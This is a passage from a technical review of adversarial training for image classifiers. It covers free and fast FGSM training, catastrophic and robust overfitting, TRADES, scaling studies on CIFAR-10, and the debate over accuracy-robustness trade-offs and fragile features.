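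*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates. It also cites challenges to the reported robustness of diffusion-based purification, in which a generative model removes the attacker's changes before classification. Some tests ran the random purification only once per image or computed its gradients incorrectly, which made these defences look stronger than they were. Because such defences are usually random and run many steps on each image, they fall outside RobustBench's entry rules, and a good AutoAttack score is much weaker evidence of their robustness.

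## Cheaper and stronger forms of adversarial training

PGD adversarial training withstood the attacks that broke most rival defences, but few laboratories had enough computing power to use it on large datasets. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a wide CIFAR-10 network took about 90 hours to train with 7-step PGD, compared with 13 hours for ordinary training. One group used 128 graphics processors for ImageNet. Researchers have since cut the training time for a modestly robust CIFAR-10 network to a few minutes. They have also used more data and far more computation to raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 44% to at least 74%.

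### "Free" adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training uses each backward pass of the attack only for the image gradient, and the weights don't move until the attack has finished. But backpropagation works from the output back to the input, so one backward pass can supply the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the image together. "Free" adversarial training uses both:

1. Load a batch of images and add the change δ left over from the previous batch.
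2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and compute both gradients.
3. Move the weights a small step against their gradient.
4. Move each value of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to between −ε and ε.
5. Return to line 2 until the batch has had m passes, then load the next batch.

With m = 8, every batch gets eight attack steps and eight weight updates. Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs (passes through the training set) by m, so the total number of updates stays the same as in ordinary training. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with 20-step PGD and 10 restarts:

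| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 45.94% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

Free training with m = 8 matched 7-step PGD training in a seventh of the time. Clean accuracy falls as m grows, even when training without an attack, because the network trains on the same few images many times before it moves on to others. The attack is also always one update out of date, since line 4 uses a gradient computed before line 3 updated the weights.

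The benefit of free training was less clear on ImageNet. With perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-50 had 31.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD after free training and 36.3% after 2-step PGD training, which took 3.5 times as long. Free training of a larger network, ResNet-152, nearly closed this gap, reaching 36.0% in about 2.4 times the free-trained ResNet-50's training time.

*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries the adversarial change to each image over from one epoch to the next, so that a few new steps build on the earlier attack. Esfandiari and colleagues also update the weights and the image changes side by side throughout training. Their proof that this converges assumes a loss that is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the change to the image, and they acknowledge that deep networks satisfy neither condition.

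Free training is still used, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which trains all its robust models this way. Research on the inner workings of language models has also adopted the idea of carrying an attack over from one batch to the next. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) keeps one set of adversarial variables throughout training and improves it by three steps on each batch. Because a carried-over attack might get stuck at a poor local maximum, the evaluation starts a new attack for every batch and gives it more steps.

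### "Fast" training with FGSM and a random start

Free training takes steps as large as those of FGSM, yet it produces networks that resist PGD, which FGSM training did not. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, looked for the difference. A change made for one batch of images is hardly a sensible starting point for the next, so they suspected that free training works mainly because δ doesn't start at zero. They returned to FGSM and gave it a random start. For each image, their method draws a random change η between −ε and ε for every pixel value and takes one step from there:

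δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

Like plain FGSM training, this takes about twice as much computation per epoch as ordinary training. Tramèr and colleagues had earlier tried a random start with smaller random changes and a smaller step, but their networks did not reliably resist PGD.

Wong and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts as the test:

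| Starting point | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Change from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Training with the 10/255 step took 12 minutes on one graphics processor. Most of the time saved came from elsewhere, however. Wong and colleagues borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for training networks quickly. One is a learning rate that rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, which cuts the number of epochs. The other is arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. These are the minutes each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy:

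| Training | Original code | With the DAWNBench techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 7-step PGD | 4,966 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 674 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with a random start | – | 6.3 |

The original code also trained larger networks for 205 epochs, so comparing the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the techniques. But when every method uses these techniques, FGSM is less than three times as fast as PGD. Wong and colleagues call FGSM training "as effective as" PGD training. That holds for the older published scores but not for their own rerun, in which 7-step PGD with the same techniques reached 50.69% after 69 minutes of training, 4.6 points more than the best FGSM version.

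FGSM is a weak attack, so these networks might only be masking their gradients. Wong and colleagues checked this on MNIST with formal verification, which calculates exactly how many images a small network classifies correctly under every allowed change. At ε = 0.1, they proved the FGSM-trained network robust on 96.8% of images and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. The calculation takes too long for larger networks or for ε = 0.3.

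### Catastrophic overfitting

The two versions that scored 0.00% failed because of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, a fairly robust network loses all its accuracy under PGD within an epoch or two, while its accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one such collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, the model's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%, so FGSM had been solving the inner problem almost as well as PGD.

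FGSM finds the worst change exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. To measure how nearly this holds, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as the average value of

cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

where η is a random change within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The gradient at the original image then gave almost no information about the loss elsewhere in the ball, which fits the sharp curvature that Tramèr and colleagues had described.

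The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector, which responds to differences between neighbouring pixels and therefore amplifies noise. On a clean image its output was mostly negative, so most of the ReLU units after it were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, so the gradient ran through different units. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

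Andriushchenko and Flammarion also argued that a random start helps because it makes the final change shorter. Some pixel values start near one edge of the allowed range and move towards the other, so they end up less than ε from the original. With α = 10/255, the average length is about the same as if every value had moved by 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should then work as well, and it did, with 45.35% robust accuracy compared with 45.60%. Wong and colleagues had suggested instead that the network needs to see changes throughout the ball, whereas FGSM from zero produces only its corners. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every PGD training example to a corner, robust accuracy was 50.64%, about the same as the 50.48% from ordinary PGD.

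With a slightly shorter step, the problem still appears, but at a larger budget. FGSM with a random start worked at budgets up to 9/255 but scored 0% at 10/255. Free training and 2-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets.

#### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and kept the last weights from before robust accuracy dropped. With this check, the version that started from zero reached 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14%, 14 points below that of the collapsed network.

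GradAlign, the remedy of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

The penalty grows when the gradient changes direction inside the ball, so training can no longer lower the loss by curving the loss surface. The penalty's weight λ was 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts, averaged over five training runs without early stopping. Each network was trained and tested at the same budget.

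| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| 2-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| 2-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The 9.92% for 2-step PGD has a standard deviation of 14 points, so results varied widely between runs. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, FGSM with GradAlign scored 44.54% and FGSM with a random start scored 42.80%. Both scores were lower than under PGD by similar amounts, so GradAlign doesn't seem to mask gradients.

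GradAlign has to differentiate through a gradient, which makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone. Judging by the number of passes, 2-step PGD needs only about one and a half times as much computation as FGSM. At 8/255, it therefore needs less computation than FGSM with GradAlign and is slightly more robust, so GradAlign is worth using only at budgets where the faster methods collapse. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign had little to improve. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start surprisingly collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%.

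Catastrophic overfitting is still an active research problem. *SORA* (2026) proposes a new attack for fast training and includes plain FGSM training as a baseline because it is known to collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* tests a newer penalty, AAER, on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the single-step method N-FGSM reached 22.68% accuracy alone and 22.93% with AAER, compared with 23.78% for 10-step PGD training. At 32/255, N-FGSM alone fell to 0.00%, while N-FGSM with AAER kept 3.46% and 10-step PGD training kept 4.13%. Single-step training can thus come within about a percentage point of PGD training on that dataset, though accuracy at 32/255 is very low for every method.

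### TRADES

The cheaper methods approximate the loss of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes the loss itself:

min over θ of E[L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a list of probabilities p is from another list q. It is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes, which is zero when the lists are the same and positive otherwise. The first term of the objective is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the largest change in the network's prediction that an attacker can cause within the ball.

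The Mądry loss depends only on the attacked image. Suppose there are two classes, and network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under the worst attack. Network B gives it 0.6 in both cases. The Mądry loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 for both networks, although A is far more confident on the clean image. For A, the clean loss is 0.11 and the KL divergence is 0.23, while for B they are 0.51 and 0. The TRADES loss is lower for A when β = 1 (0.33 against 0.51) but lower for B when β = 5 (0.51 against 1.24). The networks' TRADES losses are equal at β ≈ 1.8. A designer can therefore use β to balance accuracy on clean images against stability under attack.

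The KL penalty does not use the correct label y, so when an image is misclassified, the penalty still pushes the network's predictions on nearby images towards the same wrong answer. Only the clean loss pushes towards the right one. But because it needs no labels, the penalty can also use unlabelled images.

To maximise the KL term, PGD must start from a random point rather than the original image. At the original image the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and the sign step would leave the image unchanged.

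Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the compute that TRADES needs with a 10-step attack, using one forward pass as the unit. They assumed that a backward pass takes 1 unit if it computes only the image gradient and 2 if it computes the weight gradient. The ten attack steps then take 20 units, and the clean prediction that the attack compares against takes 1. Computing the final loss on the clean and attacked images takes 2, and the backward pass through both takes 4. The total is 27 units, compared with 3 for an ordinary training step, so TRADES takes about nine times as much compute. The K + 1 rule would give 11 times as much, because it treats every backward pass as taking the same compute.

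The TRADES network that Gowal and colleagues attacked was about nine points more robust than the Mądry network, but the two differed in other ways, so the new loss may not explain the whole gap.

### Robust overfitting

One of those other respects is when training stops. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described robust overfitting, in which a network's robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion note, the same work found that properly tuned PGD training outperformed more recently published methods. Some apparent gains from new loss functions may therefore have come from comparing them with a PGD network that had trained for too long.

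Robust overfitting is a gradual decline in robustness on test images, and it affects PGD training too. It is easy to confuse with catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images because the training attack has stopped working. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained FGSM with GradAlign for up to 200 epochs and saw no catastrophic overfitting, but test robustness still became slightly worse after more than 30 epochs, so preventing catastrophic overfitting evidently doesn't prevent robust overfitting.

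The usual remedy is early stopping. The researcher sets aside some images as a validation set, attacks them during training, and keeps the weights with the highest robust accuracy on them. If the researcher chooses the weights by their score on the test images instead, the reported accuracy will be too high. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for both the best and the last weights of networks trained with FGSM, PGD, TRADES and the related method MART. The gap between them shows how much a method depends on stopping at the right moment.

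### More data, averaged weights and larger networks

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network trained for 200 epochs goes through each of them 200 times. Adding more images can reduce overfitting. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* used an ordinary classifier to label additional photographs for training. RobustBench lists the resulting network at 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 15 points above the Mądry network.

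Later researchers trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, used it to make millions of extra images, and ran adversarial training on these together with the originals. A copy of the leaderboard in Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query* includes a ResNet-18 trained this way on 100 million generated images, with 58.63% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The same type of network scored 46.95% after 10-step PGD training in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*. The two training recipes differ in other ways, but a gap of nearly 12 points suggests the data mattered a great deal. The leaderboard does not mark the first network as using extra data, because that label refers to additional real images. Anyone comparing two entries "without extra data" should check whether one of them used generated images.

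Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps, improved the generated images further. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used them to reach 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack with a network of 267 million weights. Peng and colleagues raised this to 71.07% the same year by changing the network's architecture.

The Wang recipe also averages the weights. Alongside the network in training, it keeps a second set of weights θ̄ and updates it after every training step:

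θ̄ ← 0.995 · θ̄ + 0.005 · θ

The average covers roughly the last 200 steps and smooths out the jumps between individual updates. The researcher tests θ̄ instead of the final θ. Bartoldson and colleagues kept this setting fixed in all their experiments, so their results don't show how much it contributes.

Larger networks usually do better if they get enough training. But with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must train on fewer images, and beyond some size this reduces robustness more than the extra weights increase it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights with the same computation that Wang and colleagues had used for one of 267 million. The smaller network trained on more images and reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher.

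### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether more computation alone would solve CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of the image generators, which differed in quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. The generators' FIDs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Every run used TRADES with β = 5 and a 10-step attack, and in most cases the network saw each image once. The experiments took more than 200 training runs and over 10²² arithmetic operations.

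They then fitted formulas that predict the TRADES loss on test images from the number of weights N and the number of training images D. For perfect generated images, one of the formulas is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The 0.48 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images.

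A second fit converts loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on the margin loss, which gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack does:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

With L = 0.48, the predicted accuracy is 89.8%, so the study claims that robustness levels off near 90%. Another formula from the same study leaves a loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8%. For one of the best real generators, with an FID of 1.76, the remaining loss is 0.56, which corresponds to 83.8%. All these limits are well above the accuracy of any network in the study, so they depend on the trends continuing unchanged. Better architectures or training methods could also change the formulas.

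The predictions helped researchers choose better training settings. According to all the formulas, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their computing budget. Bartoldson and colleagues matched that network's robustness with 20% less computation, then used more computation to train a network of 366 million weights on 500 million images, counting repeats. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Training it took more than 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

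#### Images that no longer show their label

Tests at 8/255 assume that the attack leaves an image's true label unchanged. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team classified the attacked images and rated their confidence, and the language model GPT-4 also classified them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifications matched the original label or if one person chose that label with high confidence.

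By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. A robust network's gradients tend to follow the shapes people use to recognize objects, so an attack on it can produce a picture that looks like another class to people too.

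Assuming people would recognise all 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the formula predicts for the network. The agreement is suggestive, but the sample was only three people, all from the research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions of the same 2,629 images, so some of their errors come from the images being small and blurry, not from the attack.

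Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network still misclassifies 1,902 attacked images in which at least some judges could recognise the original class, so invalid images explain a little over a quarter of its errors. They matter more as scores approach 90%, where a network could gain accuracy only by giving the original label to images that now show something else.

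### CIFAR-10 scores since 2018

The table shows how robust accuracy at 8/255 has changed. *Auto-ART* gives the leaderboard figure for fast training, and Bartoldson and colleagues give the figures from 2023 onwards.

| Year | Training | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry network, 7-step PGD | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 2018 | The same Mądry network | AutoAttack | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Free, m = 8 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 46.33% |
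| 2019 | TRADES | MultiTargeted | 53.07% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | AutoAttack | 59.53% |
| 2020 | FGSM with a random start | AutoAttack | 43.21% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 58.63% |
| 2021 | Top RobustBench entry that year | AutoAttack | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues, diffusion images | AutoAttack | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues, new architecture | AutoAttack | 71.07% |
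| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | AutoAttack | 73.71% |

Only the AutoAttack rows are directly comparable. In those rows, fast training scored slightly below the 2018 baseline, so its contribution was speed. The large gains came from training on more images, and the later gains also came from using more computation.

The methods that need less compute scored much lower on ImageNet at 4/255. Under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts, FGSM with a random start reached 30.18% accuracy and free training reached 31.08%. Both results date from 2020 and come from a ResNet-50 trained without generated data, so they are a historical baseline and not the best that adversarial training can do on ImageNet.

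## What adversarial training costs and what it leaves unprotected

Adversarial training takes extra computing time and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training but 87.3% after PGD training. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. The training protects the network against one kind of change, usually a small one to every pixel, but an attacker may use a different kind.

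### A task on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that on some tasks no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Their example has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an input with one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
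- Each weak feature, x₂ to x_{d+1}, is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as y only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the same sign as y 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

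An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. Their average then has mean −0.03y, and a classifier that relies on it is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature, x₁, is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Combining the features doesn't avoid the conflict. Suppose x₁ is correct and the attacker has made the weak features look like those of the other class. The altered input looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose x₁ happens to be wrong. The classifier must give both inputs the same answer, so it can be right about only one of them. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked inputs and the second only 5% of clean ones. Each percentage point of clean error can therefore buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general,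 a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. More training data can't raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the data distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. With few training images, adversarial training increased accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly on MNIST, because the altered images acted as extra training data. With more training images, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks.

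### Whether real images have this conflict

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image datasets don't resemble this example. An attacker can make two images from different classes coincide only if the images are at most 2ε apart, since each can move by ε. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes, leaving out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN, a set of house numbers, and in Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet classes.

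| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The MNIST classes are far enough apart even for the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

They then proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives a perfect robust classifier. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Tsipras and colleagues' example doesn't meet this condition, because its normal distributions overlap and the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

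However, the nearest-class rule needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class. A training set contains only a sample of those images, so the proof doesn't show how to train the classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that a perfect classifier might exist while networks still relied on fragile features, in which case robust training would reduce accuracy by removing those features. The two theorems are compatible, and the dispute is mostly about which one is the better guide to training on real images.

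*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) makes a different objection, that the attacker in the two-class example doesn't produce proper adversarial examples by the paper's definition. The numbers above make this plausible, because among clean inputs with x₁ = +1 and a weak-feature average of −0.03, those from class −1 outnumber those from class +1 by more than three million to one. The attack has arguably changed the correct label, as it did for the CIFAR-10 images that no longer matched their labels.

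If the conflict isn't inherent, the lost accuracy must have another cause, which Yang and colleagues think is poor generalisation from training images to test images. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 93.5% accuracy under 10-step PGD on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. They tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES with β = 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The benefit was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where adding dropout to PGD training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

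More data appears to have recovered much of the lost accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 500 million generated images, and it reached 93.68% clean accuracy, only 1.5 points below the 95.2% of the undefended network from 2018. Their network was also larger and used far more computation. Adversarial training may still reduce accuracy somewhat, because a modern network can exceed 95.2% with ordinary training, but most of the original eight-point loss evidently came from limited data and training methods.

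### Why robust learning can need more data

In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data produces a classifier that is both accurate and robust. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task on which such a classifier exists but takes many more examples to learn than one that is only accurate.

Their Gaussian model also has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input x is yθ\* plus noise, where θ\* is a fixed vector of d numbers and the noise in each position has standard deviation σ. The Euclidean length of θ\* is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of w·x.

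Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ\* is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. After one training example, w is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 terms. On a new input, the average margin is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy exceeds 99.9%.

An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The attacker chooses the sign of each change based on w, so the noise in w adds to the damage instead of cancelling. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the margin by about 10,200, and the classifier is right only about half the time. Averaging four training examples halves the noise in w, so the same attack lowers the margin by only about 5,400, and robust accuracy exceeds 99.9%.

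Schmidt and colleagues proved how the requirement grows with the number of inputs. When σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for 1% clean error. For ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, the averaging method reaches 1% robust error if the number of examples n satisfies

n ≥ c · ε²√d

for some constant c. They also proved a lower limit for every learning method, including neural networks. At the largest noise level, with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples (again up to a constant), the expected robust error is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. If d becomes 100 times as large, one example still suffices for clean accuracy, but the averaging method needs about ten times as many for robustness.

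The constants are unknown for real photographs, so the theorem can't be used to predict how many images CIFAR-10 requires. It is still consistent with what happens in training. Schmidt and colleagues found that a PGD-trained network fully fit the CIFAR-10 training set under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. When they trained on SVHN subsets of increasing size, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

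The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every input value is +1 or −1, similar to the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounded each value to +1 or −1 needed no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. This fits the thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network.

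### Fragile features

In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features predict the label well but are easy to change. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, claims that real images contain such features and that adversarial examples exploit them.

A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A fragile feature, which the paper calls non-robust, is useful only when there is no attack.

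To test whether networks can learn from fragile features alone, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that appear to have the wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image.
3. Use PGD to make a small change that causes the network to classify the image as t.
4. Label the altered image t, even though people still see the original class.
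5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The target was random in one version and depended on the original class in the other, so that every cat, for example, became a "dog". A network that learned the visible shapes from that second set would call cats dogs and get almost every test image wrong. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy with random targets and 43.7% with fixed ones, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. It must have learned something from the small changes that also helps to classify unaltered images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

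Adversarial training may reduce clean accuracy because it prevents the network from using fragile features that carry real information about the label. Networks trained separately on similar data probably learn similar fragile features, which would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

#### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that an attack towards a random target also slightly strengthens robust features of that target, such as its typical colours. He trained a linear model on ten features he knew were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random targets but only 6.81%, below chance, with the fixed ones. Some of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets may therefore come from robust features. The 43.7% with fixed targets is harder to attribute to them, because there the robust features point to the wrong answer.

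Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples can exist without useful features. He modified PGD to fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on its target but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, a network trained on the modified attack's images had 2.5% accuracy on correctly labelled images, while one trained on ordinary PGD images with the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had 23.7%.

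He also constructed a task with no fragile features, in which a network had to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9 on this task. But 10% of the training labels were wrong, and for a network that had memorised them, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its output on almost every test image. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed fragile features cause every adversarial example. They argue that removing the other causes would still leave networks vulnerable.

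A third objection is that fragile features may not be useful in general. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) constructed image sets that contained mainly robust or mainly fragile features. They trained models on each set using ordinary supervised learning and three methods that learn from images without labels, then compared their accuracy with that of models trained on natural images. In the worst case across the four methods, the robust CIFAR-10 set gave 79.1% of the natural images' accuracy and the fragile set gave 30.7%. Fragile features may thus be shortcuts that mainly help supervised classifiers.

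Crawford and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples exploit a flaw in one network alone and how often they change features that other networks use too. They attacked one network and checked how much the predictions of four others changed, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between predictions on clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 suggests a flaw in the attacked network alone. For an ordinary network, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. PGD therefore exploits both kinds of weakness, but at the usual budget of 8/255 it mostly changes shared features.

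The evidence is weaker for the claim that removing fragile features from a dataset makes ordinary training robust. Ilyas and colleagues built such a dataset from the features of an adversarially trained network. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network on their own version, its accuracy was 42.2% under perturbations of size 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 61.6% at 8/255. They found that the network trained on their dataset again relied on fragile features.

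### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training doesn't provide the same protection at larger budgets. Crawford and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 100-step targeted PGD:

| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% |
| 5/255 | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 14.2% |
| 32/255 | 1.4% |

Each attack targeted one chosen class, which is harder than causing any error, so these accuracies are higher than they would be under an untargeted attack. Doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 still removed more than three quarters of the remaining accuracy.

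Other norms allow changes that the ℓ∞ ball excludes. A model that is robust to every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to be robust to every ℓ2 change only up to a length of 8/255, or about 0.031. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, about 16 times as large.

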